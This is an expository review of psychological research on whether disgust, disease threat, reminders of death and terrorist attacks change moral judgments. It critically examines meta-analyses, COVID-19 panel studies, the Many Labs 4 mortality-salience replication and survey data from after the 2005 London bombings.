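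Even 0.30 isn't purely an effect of inducing disgust. Only 40 studies were about trait sensitivity, so at least nine of the 49 correlational studies must be among the 61 on momentary disgust. Salvo and colleagues sorted 45 of those 61 by method. The 17 that used tastes, smells, sounds and other sensory stimuli averaged 0.41, the seven that used dirty surroundings averaged 0.05, and the 21 that involved cleaning or reminders of cleanliness averaged 0.00. Weighted by number of participants, the 45 studies average about 0.15. For all 61 to average 0.30, the other 16 would have to average about 0.7 or 0.8.

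Those 16 probably include the correlational studies. If people rate both how disgusting and how wrong they find an act, the two ratings will tend to agree. The elicitation hypothesis predicts this even if a bad smell doesn't change anyone's moral judgments.

The figures of 0.15 and 0.17 are close partly by accident. Landy and Goodwin left out most of the cleaning experiments, and without those the sensory and dirty-room studies average about 0.26. But the studies that Salvo and colleagues list for this analysis don't include the replications by Ghelfi and colleagues or the two large experiments by Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, although both papers had appeared before the search ended in October 2021. Adding their 2,549 participants, with effects near zero, would lower the average from 0.26 to about 0.15. By these rough calculations, little of the apparent conflict between the two meta-analyses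 remains.

Salvo and colleagues also included a wider range of outcomes, such as political orientation, religiosity, attitudes to other groups and feelings of guilt. Disgust was more closely related to views on religion (0.68) and sexuality (0.38) than to views on social issues (0.06), though this difference wasn't significant once they removed outliers. One of their smaller comparisons covered eight studies that were more like the case of a smell in the room, because the disgust wasn't aimed at anyone and participants judged other people. The average effect in those studies was −0.03.

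Salvo and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias. Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, gave a $p$-value of .85. A similar test based on ranks gave .53, or .08 without outliers. But they report these results only for all the studies combined, which could hide bias in the experiments. The trait studies had about 279 participants on average and the others about 115, so large studies with large correlations can balance small experiments with inflated effects and make the funnel plot look symmetrical. Unlike Landy and Goodwin, Salvo and colleagues had no unpublished results to compare with the published ones, which they list as a limitation.

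### People who are easily disgusted

The link between moral judgment and trait disgust sensitivity is much better established. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 effects from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of .23. In the units used for the experiments, this is

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.46}{0.973} \approx 0.47$$

That is over four times the effect of inducing disgust, and close to the 0.54 that Salvo and colleagues found for trait sensitivity. But it roughly compares people one standard deviation above the average in disgust sensitivity with people one standard deviation below it. Comparing the more sensitive half of the population with the less sensitive half would give only about 0.37. In an experiment, $d$ instead depends on how strongly the researchers disgusted people. A converted correlation and an experimental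 effect therefore share units but measure different things, which is another problem with averaging them.

The trait correlation also varies with the kind of judgment. *Disgust sensitivity is primarily associated with purity* reports five studies with 1,104 people, in which disgust sensitivity correlated at .40 with condemning purity violations, more strongly than with condemning other violations. Inducing disgust did not affect purity judgments more than other judgments. The stronger trait correlation with purity may be partly due to overlap between the two questionnaires. Someone who says that bodily fluids are revolting in one will probably say something similar about an act involving bodily fluids in the other.

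In *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza tested whether the link is specific to disgust. In one study, 251 people rated how strongly pictures made them feel a particular emotion, then rated the wrongness of acts, such as a carjacking, shown in other pictures. Half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Being easily disgusted correlated with harsher judgments at .35, as did being easily angered. The correlations for sadness, fear and tension were .43, .34 and .33.

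The link isn't limited to morality either. In another of their studies, people who were more easily disgusted also judged imprudent acts, such as eating junk food, more harshly. In others, they rated people who behaved foolishly as less competent and gave slightly more extreme ratings of faces and paintings. Landy and Piazza attribute all this to strong feelings in general, but some of the pattern could come from how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to choose the ends of a scale will report intense disgust, intense sadness and extreme wrongness without feeling more than anyone else. Disgust did have the strongest correlation with judgments of moral violations in their first study (.30, compared with .18 for irritation), so these results don't rule out a modest extra role for it.

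A correlation between traits can't show that a passing feeling changes a judgment. Suppose one reader is easily disgusted and rates the wallet story 75 whatever the room smells like, while another is hard to disgust and always rates it 68. Across many such pairs, disgust sensitivity would predict harsh judgment quite well, though no smell had changed anyone's rating. Even if disgust did make the first reader stricter, rather than strictness making the reader more easily disgusted, it may have done so slowly, through years of avoiding certain people and habits, until the reader's view no longer depended on feeling sick.

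### Where the debate stands

Researchers still disagree. In *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), Landy presents the debate as a thesis and an antithesis with several possible syntheses. The paper covers trait studies and disgust at moral wrongs as well as induced disgust. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* similarly says the experiments leave it unclear whether the effects of incidental disgust replicate, are unique to disgust, or can be found at all.

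*Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, a set of lecture notes from a 2025–26 university course, roughly agrees with Landy and Goodwin about the pooled experiments, but accepts because of the ginger studies that disgust sometimes influences moral intuitions. The notes also raise an objection that neither meta-analysis can answer. Theories such as Haidt's are about quick intuitions, while nearly all the experiments measured considered judgments. A smell might sway someone's first reaction, but a few seconds' thought might undo the change before they answer. Researchers could test this by making a random half of participants answer almost immediately. But if disgust shifted the hurried answers by 0.11 and the unhurried ones not at all, they would need more than 10,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

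## Disease cues and the COVID-19 pandemic

An epidemic can worry people for months, much longer than the few minutes that a smell lasts in a laboratory. If defences against infection influence morality, as the behavioural immune system theory suggests, people surrounded by disease should give more weight to purity, and plausibly to loyalty and authority. Before 2020, much of the evidence for this came from comparing places with different amounts of disease.

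### Places with more disease

Van Leeuwen, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Regional variation in pathogen prevalence predicts endorsement of group-focused moral concerns*, found that people endorsed the binding foundations more strongly in countries with a history of widespread infectious disease. They found no such pattern for care and fairness. The link remained after they controlled for national income and each person's politics, gender, education and age.

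But present-day disease levels didn't predict the binding foundations. If people adjust their morals to the infections around them, current levels should matter most. A link with past levels fits better with customs that developed slowly and outlasted the diseases. If so, there is little reason to expect moral judgments to shift within weeks of an outbreak.

Comparisons between countries also face a statistical objection known as Galton's problem. Significance tests usually treat each country as a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring countries often share ancestors, religions and climates. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, point out that ignoring this means assuming that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than Zimbabwe. A correlation across 50 independent countries is significant at about .28, but if those countries fall into ten groups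 of five near-copies, there are only ten independent cases and the correlation has to reach about .63.

Bromham and colleagues reanalysed published data on 50 countries. They tested several traits related to moral foundations, but not the foundations themselves. After they controlled for shared ancestry and geographic distance, the links between parasites and authoritarianism or democracy were weak or absent. Parasites explained traditionalism, religiosity and collectivism no better than climate, biodiversity or population size did. Infectious diseases are more common in the tropics, so they will correlate with almost anything else that varies with latitude.

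One response is to study societies that aren't neighbours. In *Pathogens and Politics*, Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld (2013) found that parasites predicted authoritarian rule in a standard sample of traditional small-scale societies, chosen partly to avoid neighbours. Bromham and colleagues reply that such samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. The sample includes both the Maori and the Marquesans, who probably resemble each other more than either resembles the Balinese.

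In *Pathogens are linked to human moral systems across time and space*, Atari, Reimer and colleagues (2022) compared 2,834 US counties using a model that allows neighbouring counties to resemble each other. Counties with more deaths from infectious disease scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity, but not on care or fairness. A county one standard deviation above average in such deaths scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on purity, compared with 0.64 for a county one standard deviation above average in conservatism.

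Many counties had very few respondents, so the county scores are estimates from a model that also used demographic information. Counties with older residents probably have more deaths from infection, and the model may also assign them higher purity scores. That could produce a correlation even if germs didn't influence anyone's morals. In the same paper, past disease levels predicted authority and purity across 34 countries, but the researchers only grouped countries by continent, which doesn't account for similarities between countries on the same continent. An earlier study of US states, *Moral concerns across the United States* (Van Leeuwen, Koenig and colleagues, 2014), concluded that none of the theories it tested, including the disease theory, explained the moral differences well.

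### Reminding people of infection

Experiments avoid these problems by reminding a random half of the participants about disease. In 2012, Damian Murray and Mark Schaller reported that people who had recalled feeling vulnerable to germs expressed more conformist attitudes. But conformity isn't the same as moral judgment, and the few experiments that measure something closer to moral judgment give less support for an effect of disease reminders.

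Henderson and Schnall (2021), in *Disease and Disapproval*, ran a study on 17 March 2020, six days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. They had 206 people in Washington State and Maine read a *New York Times* article about either the dangers of the coronavirus or national parks. Participants then rated how wrong 60 acts were, 12 for each of the five original moral foundations. The coronavirus article had no effect on these ratings.

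It didn't make people more worried about the virus either, so this is weak evidence about the effects of worry. The virus was all over the news that week, and a few minutes of reading about national parks is unlikely to have taken people's minds off it. The study was also too small to reliably detect an effect much below $d = 0.4$.

Maciej Karwowski and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Poland and the United States that did make participants more anxious. According to *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement*, it still didn't make them more socially conservative in either country. This null result is more informative because the reminder had worked. By contrast, Atari and colleagues count an experiment with 334 people among their evidence for a connection between infection and purity. With two equal groups, a study of that size can reliably detect only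 a $d$ of about 0.3 or more, so the result would need a larger replication.

### Foundation scores before and after the virus arrived

An actual epidemic is a much stronger cue than a newspaper article, but it reaches nearly everyone at once, which leaves researchers without a control group. For example, one team reported that support for Republican candidates rose after the 2014 Ebola outbreak began in the United States. Others replied that opinion on one day resembles opinion on the day before, so a drift unrelated to Ebola could produce the same pattern. This is Galton's problem again, because neighbouring days, like neighbouring countries, are not independent observations.

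COVID-19 allowed a better test, because some researchers had measured people's moral foundations shortly before it spread. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic*, by Irina Vartanova and colleagues, uses answers that 332 Americans gave online to versions of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* in September 2019 or February 2020, when the researchers were surveying them for unrelated reasons. Between 12 March and 10 May 2020, 237 of them answered the same questions again, so the gap between a person's two sets of answers ranged from about four weeks to almost eight months.

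Partly because of a study of the 2005 London bombings, the researchers expected the binding foundations to rise, especially among liberals. But no foundation changed systematically in the whole sample, among liberals, or among the people who felt most threatened by the virus. The results are compatible with an average rise in purity of at most about 0.1 points on the scale from 0 to 5, or 0.6 points on the 30-point total. This is much less than the two-point rise in the earlier example of the bad smell.

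Testing the same people twice makes a small study more sensitive, because stable differences between people cancel out. If $r$ is the correlation between people's first and second scores, the smallest effect that $n$ people give an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

$$d \approx \frac{2.8}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Here 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the earlier sample-size calculation. If $r$ is between .7 and .8, which is plausible for a questionnaire like this, the smallest $d$ that a study of 237 people could detect is about 0.12 to 0.14. A study that surveyed different people before and after would need about 1,600 people to detect a $d$ of 0.14. For the 123 or so liberals, the smallest detectable $d$ is between 0.16 and 0.20.

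A smaller shift could still have occurred. Vartanova and colleagues review three other studies that measured the same people before and during the pandemic. Right-wing authoritarianism, which includes support for obedience and convention, rose by a $d$ of about 0.15 in Poland and 0.05 in the United Kingdom. In the United States, endorsement of gender stereotypes rose by about 0.1. Political conservatism didn't change in the two studies that measured it. The American increase was unrelated to how threatened people felt, and the British one was only weakly related, so the pandemic may have caused these shifts in some other way, if it caused them at all.

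The study has other limits. Participants had taken nine different versions of the questionnaire, some short and therefore noisy. Those who first answered in February 2020 may already have been worried, although the result was the same among people who had taken the full questionnaire months earlier. The second survey covered only the first weeks of the pandemic. Vartanova and colleagues also suggest that people may answer such questions by recalling past judgments, in which case the scores would lag behind any real change.

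### Social norms in 43 countries

*Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) used a much larger survey, with 30,431 respondents in 43 countries. The researchers surveyed one group between April and December 2019 and a different group between March and July 2020. They tested the theory that danger makes societies "tighter", meaning that norms of all kinds become stronger and people punish violations more.

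Only handwashing norms became clearly stronger ($d$ = 0.32), in 41 of the 42 countries with usable data. Respondents' sense that their country has strong norms fell slightly ($d$ = 0.11), and people punished violations slightly less often. Both changes go against the theory. Disapproval of acts such as stealing shared resources or listening to music on headphones at a funeral hardly changed. An equivalence test suggested that any overall change in these norms was smaller than a $d$ of 0.1, though the researchers chose that threshold after the main analysis.

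The respondents were mostly city dwellers and often students, so older people, who had more to fear from the virus, may have reacted differently. But because the sample was large, a general increase in strictness is unlikely, at least in the first few months of the pandemic.

### Personal values

Findings on personal values are less settled. Most studies use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts values into four groups: conservation (security, conformity and tradition), openness to change, self-transcendence (caring about other people and nature) and self-enhancement (success and power). These values are goals in life, so they differ from moral foundations, but conservation overlaps with the authority foundation and self-transcendence with the care foundation.

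For *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (2022), Daniel, Bardi and colleagues tracked Australians' values from 2017. The values were stable for three years, but in April 2020 conservation values became more important to people and openness to change became less important. By the end of the year, openness had recovered, while self-transcendence had fallen. The changes were larger among people who worried about the pandemic. In an account for SPSP, the researchers add that conservation values hadn't returned to their earlier level by late 2020, although few Australians had caught the virus.

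The three stable years before 2020 make this study more convincing than a single comparison of before and after, because values also change without any crisis. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies and found that conservation values changed about as much when only time passed ($g$ = 0.46) as across all the events together ($g$ = 0.40). However, the results varied so much between studies that neither average means much, and the analysis has no separate category for pandemics.

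Studies in other countries don't agree on a direction:

- In Poland, Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, compared 215 people's values nine months before the first lockdown with their values during it. Security and conformity became more important, but so did caring, which fell in Australia.
- In Slovenia, Potocan and Nedelko (2023), in *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19*, found that all four groups of values fell among 85 business students and later moved back towards their earlier levels. A drop in everything at once may only mean that the students were less enthusiastic about rating things.
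- In Russia, Korsunava (2025), in *Basic human values during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used four surveys from 2020 to 2022 and found small, mostly short-lived changes. Conformity fell slightly at the start.
- In Austria, the University of Salzburg's *Changing Values. The Rise in Conservatism in the Corona Crisis* (2021) reports growing conservatism over the first year, from the same international survey project as the Russian data.
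- In Italy, Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, found no average change between the summer of 2020 and the deadly second wave in November. But individuals did change, in different directions, and people who had lost income were more likely to attach greater importance to conservation.

The Italian result suggests that money worries may have mattered as well as infection. Lockdowns, job losses and the virus arrived together, so even the careful Australian study can't show that fear of disease was responsible.

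### Why worried people judge more harshly

In contrast to most of these results, Henderson and Schnall found a clear link between worry about COVID-19 and moral judgment. Their coronavirus article did not change how worried participants were, so they compared those who said they were somewhat or very worried about catching the virus with those who were less worried. They then repeated the comparison in two new samples.

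| Date in 2020 | Participants | Average wrongness rating (1 to 5), worried | Less worried | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 206 | 3.42 | 3.18 | 0.47 |
| 27 March | 220 | 3.43 | 3.18 | 0.42 |
| 6 May | 487 | 3.42 | 3.30 | 0.24 |

The difference held for all five foundations, including fairness and loyalty, and political views didn't explain it. The third study was preregistered. So the link is probably real, but it comes from comparing different people at the same moment, and the worried ones may have been strict for years. Someone who worries about many things might worry more about a new virus, and might judge a tenant who bribes a landlord more harshly both before and after the virus appears. Henderson and Schnall mention chronic worry and conscientiousness as possible explanations.

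Their data give some support to this reading. In the third study, the link disappeared once they controlled for how easily contamination disgusts people in general ($p$ = .94). They suggest that the pandemic had by then raised contamination disgust, since average contamination disgust was higher in May than in March. But the May participants were different people, recruited from the whole country rather than two states, and were younger on average. Showing an increase would require measuring the same people more than once.

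If worry had caused the whole difference in the first study, it would have raised the population's average rating by roughly 0.16 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, since about 65% of participants were worried. The before-and-after study by Vartanova and colleagues was large enough to detect a shift of that size easily, but it measured foundation scores rather than ratings of particular acts. It is therefore still unclear whether the pandemic made individuals harsher on unrelated wrongs, though disapproval of stealing barely changed in the norms survey, which is evidence against a large effect.

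### Changed weights and changed facts

In 2020, people started to condemn some things that they had ignored in 2019, such as standing close to a stranger in a shop. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's values changed. In the toy model from earlier, a pandemic could change either a person's weight on a foundation, $w_f$, or how badly an act violates that foundation, $x_f(a)$.

Suppose a shopper gives care a weight of 10 and purity a weight of 5. Before the pandemic, standing close to a stranger violates neither, so its rating is 0. Once standing close might infect someone, its violation of care rises to 4, and the rating becomes $10 \times 4 = 40$. The shopper cares about other people as much as before, but the facts have changed. When the danger passes, the rating should go back to 0.

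Now suppose instead the pandemic raises the shopper's weight on purity from 5 to 6. An act that violates purity without spreading infection, such as eating one's dead dog, might go from $5 \times 8 = 40$ to $6 \times 8 = 48$. Standing close to a stranger would stay at 0 unless it also came to seem impure. Harsher judgments of harmless purity violations would therefore be better evidence of a changed weight than harsher judgments of acts that spread disease, which changed facts would produce.

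The results for social norms are fairly consistent with people responding to changed facts. Failing to wash one's hands became more dangerous in 2020, while wearing headphones at a funeral did not, and only the handwashing norm became clearly stronger. The increase was mostly in situations that people thought were relevant to spreading the virus.

Five experiments with a total of nearly 3,000 Americans examined why people thought it was wrong to ignore COVID-19 rules. In the first four, participants read about John or Jane, who gives to charity and likes hiking. In one version, this person stays at home, wears a mask and keeps away from others. In the other, the person goes out several times a day and gathers in crowds. Participants rated how harmful, "disgusting", "gross" and immoral the behaviour was. In the first experiment, the average immorality rating was 1.50 out of 7 for following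 the rules and 5.37 for ignoring them.

The researchers then estimated how much of that increase the ratings of harm and impurity could each account for statistically.

| What participants judged | Share explained by harm | Share explained by impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring distancing rules: the actions | 39% | 14% |
| Ignoring distancing rules: the person's character | 32% | 21% |
| The actions, with harm to self, others and society rated separately | 53% | 10% |
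| The person's character, with the same three ratings of harm | 53% | 7% |
| Running in a park without a mask | 43% | 20% |

Harm explained people's moral judgments better than impurity did in every experiment, as one would expect if people mainly condemned a new danger. Impurity still explained a little on its own. But people who rated the behaviour as harmful nearly always rated it as gross too, with correlations above .80, so it is uncertain exactly how much each explained. The researchers also randomised only what John or Jane did, so some participants may have first decided that the behaviour was wrong and then rated it as harmful and disgusting.

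The experiments do not show that the weight on purity stayed the same, either. Coming near a stranger may have seemed more contaminating in 2020, which would also be a change in the facts, and nobody had asked these participants the same questions in 2019.

The last experiment, in February 2021, illustrates how beliefs about the facts can matter as much as the weight people give to moral concerns such as purity. Liberals usually give purity less weight than conservatives do, but the runner's lack of a mask increased liberals' ratings of both impurity and harm more than conservatives'. American liberals were more concerned about the virus at the time, so the two sides may have disagreed mainly about how dangerous the runner was.

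Other studies suggest that people applied their existing moral outlooks to the new situation. Kunnari, Francis and Sundvall (2024), in *The Changing Moral Environment*, describe a preregistered project that began before the pandemic and included three surveys. People who tended to think about moral questions in a mature and deliberative way were more likely to follow the guidelines and to condemn those who didn't. This tendency predicted both better than several measures of utilitarianism did, even after the researchers controlled for fear of COVID-19. The finding is about who moralized the new rules, so it doesn't test whether the pandemic changed anyone's moral foundations.

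Purity concerns didn't always favour disease control either. *Why we should care about moral foundations* (Pizza, Ronfard and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 453 parents in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Parents who gave more weight to authority took more precautions, including useless ones, while those who gave more weight to purity were less willing to be vaccinated. The researchers had predicted the purity result, reasoning that some people see a vaccine as contaminating the body. Caring more about purity can therefore make someone harsher on people who spread germs or more suspicious of the vaccine, depending on what they believe is impure.

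Vaccines also created new grounds for blame. *Should governments moralize health?* (2025) describes a study in which participants judged people who might have infected someone else. Vaccinated participants judged those who were unvaccinated to be more responsible, less moral and less trustworthy than unvaccinated participants did. They may have believed that these people had taken an avoidable risk with others' health, or they may have been hostile to political opponents. To distinguish these explanations from a greater concern for purity, researchers would have to follow the same people through an epidemic and ask them about both infectious acts and purity violations that can't infect anyone.

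## Physical threat, reminders of death and terrorist attacks

Physical danger need not involve disease or anything disgusting. If feeling unsafe is enough to change moral judgments, then thinking about death or living through a terrorist attack should change them too. Psychologists have studied reminders of death mainly with short writing tasks, and for terrorist attacks they rely on surveys conducted shortly before and after.

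### Judges who had just thought about dying

According to terror management theory, a reminder of death should make people stricter with anyone who breaks the rules of their culture. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (*Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, 1989) tested this on municipal court judges in a large city in the American Southwest. Each judge received a packet of questionnaires, half of which included a page asking the judge to describe what will happen as they physically die and what emotions the thought of their own death arouses. Researchers call this procedure mortality salience. All the judges then filled in a mood checklist, read a realistic case file about a woman charged with prostitution, and set her bond, the sum a defendant must put up to go free before trial.

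Of the 22 judges who returned their packets, those who had written about death set an average bond of $455, and the others $50. Each group had only about 11 judges, so a difference is significant only if $d$ is about 0.9 or more, and this one barely reached significance. The reported test statistic implies that bonds in the death group had a standard deviation of about $600. A bond can't be negative, so a few judges probably set very high bonds while most stayed well below the average.

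A second experiment with 78 students compared the third who disapproved of prostitution most with the third who disapproved least. Those who disapproved most set an average bond of $414 if they had answered the death questions and $78 if they had not. Those who disapproved least set averages of $146 and $118, a difference well within chance. Terror management theory predicts this pattern, because it holds that people reminded of death defend their own values rather than become harsher about everything. A bad mood doesn't seem to explain the result, since the death questions changed neither the students' reported mood nor their opinion of the experimenter. In a third experiment, students who had thought about death recommended a larger reward for a woman who had risked her safety to report a violent mugger.

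Hundreds of similar experiments followed. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues pooled them and found an average $d$ of about 0.8, about seven times the 0.11 that Landy and Goodwin found for incidental disgust. However, hardly any of the published estimates are below zero, according to Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research. If the true effect were 0.07, about four in ten studies with 60 participants would find a difference in the wrong direction by chance. So either the effect is large or researchers haven't published their failed studies.

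### Many Labs 4 and the dispute over exclusions

A large replication project, Many Labs 4, supports the second explanation. Richard Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat a 1994 experiment in which Americans imagined either their own death or watching television, and then rated the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. In the original, thinking about death strengthened people's preference for the pro-American writer. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, reports that the replication had more than 2,000 participants and found a $g$ of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. This interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to 0.8.

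Some of the laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had agreed to, and others designed their own. The project was meant to test whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed. It couldn't, because the team failed to find the effect "under any conditions", according to FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*.

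Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, objected that Klein and colleagues had not followed their registered plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people per condition, or 80 per laboratory. When they included only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

The objection deserves an answer, because researchers who ignore their own plan can pick whichever analysis suits them. But there is no obvious reason why leaving out small laboratories should reveal an effect. With random assignment, a small laboratory's result is noisier but not biased, and the pooled average already gives noisy results less weight.

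The two sides also disagreed about which participants to count. The original researchers had suggested that the effect might appear only in white, American-born participants, or only in those who also identified strongly with American culture. Klein and colleagues had excluded 566 people whom some laboratories had tested before the plan was registered.

Hoogeveen and colleagues therefore tried every combination of these choices in a multiverse analysis, which produced 45 datasets of between 224 and 2,225 participants. They calculated how well each dataset fit an effect compared with no effect, and most of the analyses favoured no effect. The smallest dataset could reliably detect only a $d$ of about 0.37 or more, so the project can't exclude a modest effect limited to patriotic, white, American-born people. That claim would be much narrower than the theory, which is about how humans in general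 cope with knowing they will die.

Other replications have had similar results. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments on patriotism, one with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and one with 784 Americans online, neither of which reproduced the effect. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step in the theory with 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories. They confirmed that writing about death makes death-related thoughts come to mind more easily. But the effect was strongest immediately afterwards, whereas according to the theory the important changes come after a delay.

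These replications measured attachment to one's country or thoughts of death, not how harshly participants would punish an offender. So they don't directly contradict the result with the judges, but they make it hard to trust an experiment on 22 people.

### Imagining being safe

Napier, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Superheroes for change*, tried to reduce people's sense of danger, much as the ginger experiments tried to reduce disgust. Some participants imagined being invulnerable to physical harm, while others imagined being able to fly. Flying is a sensible comparison because imagining any superpower might put people in a good mood. Conservatives and Republicans who imagined being invulnerable expressed more progressive views on social issues than those who imagined flying, but their economic views didn't change.

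Pacific Standard's *How Fear of a Physical Threat Can Foster Social Conservatism* describes the second of the two studies, which had 128 participants. Feeling invulnerable made conservatives less resistant to change but had no reliable effect on how much inequality they accepted. Liberals' attitudes stayed the same. This fits John Jost's theory that feeling threatened contributes to conservative beliefs, but only for the part of conservatism that concerns change.

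The study was small for a finding about one political group. With 64 people imagining each superpower, it could reliably detect an overall effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, but a difference between liberals and conservatives would have had to be about twice as large. Resistance to change also differs from the authority foundation, which covers deference as well as tradition. A larger experiment could give people the full moral foundations questionnaire after the same exercise.

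### Loyalty and equality after the London bombings

On 7 July 2005, four men set off bombs on the London Underground and a bus, killing 52 people and injuring 770. About six weeks earlier, a polling company had interviewed a representative sample of 931 people in Britain for a government survey on equality and prejudice. About a month after the attack, it put the same questions to a different sample of 1,100. In *Boosting Belligerence*, Van de Vyver, Houston and colleagues (2016) used the two surveys to test whether the bombings had changed people's moral foundations. They expected a shift towards conservative concerns, mainly among liberals.

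The survey measured four of the five original foundations, with one item each. Respondents rated their agreement with the loyalty and fairness items in the table from 1 to 5. For authority and care, they rated from 1 to 6 how much they were like a person described in the item. The authority item described someone who thinks people should always follow rules, even when nobody is watching, and the care item described someone who wants justice for everyone and protection for the weak. Two more pairs of statements measured prejudice; one statement was that immigrants increase crime rates.

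The table shows the estimated change for people one standard deviation to the left and right of the average political position, with 95% confidence intervals. All four measures used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Change on the left | Change on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty: "I feel loyal to Britain despite any faults it may have" | +0.21 (0.10 to 0.32) | +0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |
| Fairness: "There should be equality for all groups in Britain" | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | +0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
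| Negative attitudes towards Muslims | +0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) |
| Negative attitudes towards immigrants | +0.22 (0.10 to 0.33) | +0.03 (−0.09 to 0.14) |

If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, which is common for items like these, the changes on the left correspond to a $d$ of 0.1 to 0.2. Authority and care didn't change detectably on either side. The result for authority fits poorly with the theory that danger makes people want order, which predicts that frightened people should place more value on something like following the rules.

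Conservatives started out more loyal, so the top of the scale may have limited how much their loyalty could increase. They also started out less supportive of equality, but on a scale from 1 to 5 they still had plenty of room to become less supportive.

### How much the London surveys can show

A single item is a poor measure of a moral foundation. The fairness item asks about equality between groups, which Atari and colleagues now separate from proportionality, so the result doesn't show that people cared less about cheating or deserved rewards. The item is also close to a question about minorities. Somebody who has become warier of Muslims might hesitate over "equality for all groups" but give fairness the same weight as before when judging, say, the man who kept the cash from the wallet.

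Because each survey questioned different people, a change in who called themselves left-wing could also look like a change in loyalty. The survey gave the traditional Labour Party as its example of left-wing politics, and Labour was in government at the time. If the attack led some patriotic centrists to support the government more and describe themselves as more left-wing, average loyalty on the left would rise even if nobody had become more loyal.

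Other things happened between the surveys. London won the right to host the 2012 Olympics the day before the bombings, which may have made people prouder of Britain. Two weeks after the bombings, four more men tried and failed to bomb London's transport.

The evidence that only the left moved is weaker than the evidence that the average moved. In the second survey, people's political position hardly predicted their loyalty or their support for equality. If the way people placed themselves politically was, by chance, a worse guide to their views in that sample, the estimates for left and right would both move towards the overall average, with loyalty about 0.10 higher on the left and 0.10 lower on the right. If everyone had also become 0.11 points more loyal, loyalty would rise by 0.21 on the left and 0.01 on the right, as in the table. The same reasoning applies to the fairness item, with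 a general fall of about 0.09.

Van de Vyver and colleagues recognise this problem and tried to address it with another survey, British Social Attitudes. In their own data, the political difference in attitudes towards immigrants shrank from a $d$ of 0.39 before the attack to 0.18 after it. In British Social Attitudes it was 0.39 both later in 2005 and in 2008. They see this as evidence of a temporary convergence, but a chance result in their second survey would produce the same pattern. Interviewing for British Social Attitudes began in August 2005, about when their second survey took place, so a real convergence would have had to fade fast. With only 289 people in that 2005 comparison, the difference between 0.18 and 0.39 could also be chance.

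The paper also argues that changes in loyalty and fairness explain why prejudice rose on the left. The two foundations statistically account for about 0.06 of the 0.13-point rise in prejudice against Muslims and 0.07 of the 0.22-point rise against immigrants, which is half or less in each case. Respondents answered all the questions in one interview, so prejudice could equally have reduced their support for equality. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It describes research by Peter Hatemi and colleagues, who followed the same people over time and found that political ideology predicted later moral intuitions much better than moral intuitions predicted later ideology.

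### Other attacks

*How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2023) pooled 326 studies of more than 400,000 people, most of them in the United States, Israel and Europe. Terrorism was associated with more hostility towards other groups ($r$ = .126), more conservative attitudes ($r$ = .131) and more attachment to the nation and its leaders ($r$ = .090). These are political attitudes rather than moral foundations, but they include support for authoritarian values and for security at the expense of civil liberties. As an illustration, Godefroidt calculates that someone who felt neutral about illegal immigrants, at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, would move to about 43.

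Almost half of the studies only measured how worry or anger about terrorism correlated with political views at a single point in time. As with worry about COVID-19, the worried people may have been more conservative all along. Studies that compared people before and after a specific attack, or showed news of an attack to a random half of participants, found much weaker links. The correlation was .072 for conservative attitudes and a non-significant .044 for hostility to other groups, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.14 and 0.09 in the units of the disgust experiments. The move from 50 to 43 shrinks to a move from 50 to between 47 and 48.

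The location and the attackers matter too. The average correlation with hostility was about .16 in the United States and Israel and .08 elsewhere. It was .121 for Islamist terrorism and .056 for other kinds, which few studies examined. Attachment to the nation and its leaders rose mostly in American studies, particularly those about the attacks of 11 September 2001. If violence alone made people more protective of their group, it should matter less who committed it. People may be reacting partly to the attackers' identity, or to how politicians and journalists describe them.

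The attacks of 11 September 2001 also affected people far away. Markku Verkasalo and colleagues found that Finnish adolescents and students rated security as a more important value after the attacks than before.

Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2026), in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, updated the data for Western countries and estimated the effects of 15 individual attacks. On average, an attack shifted attitudes by $d = 0.16$. The estimate for the 2005 London bombings was 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. Later studies tend to report smaller effects, but this decline disappeared once the team allowed for the kind of study, the number of deaths and the large share of early studies that came from the United States. Some researchers had suggested that the decline meant people were getting used to terrorism.

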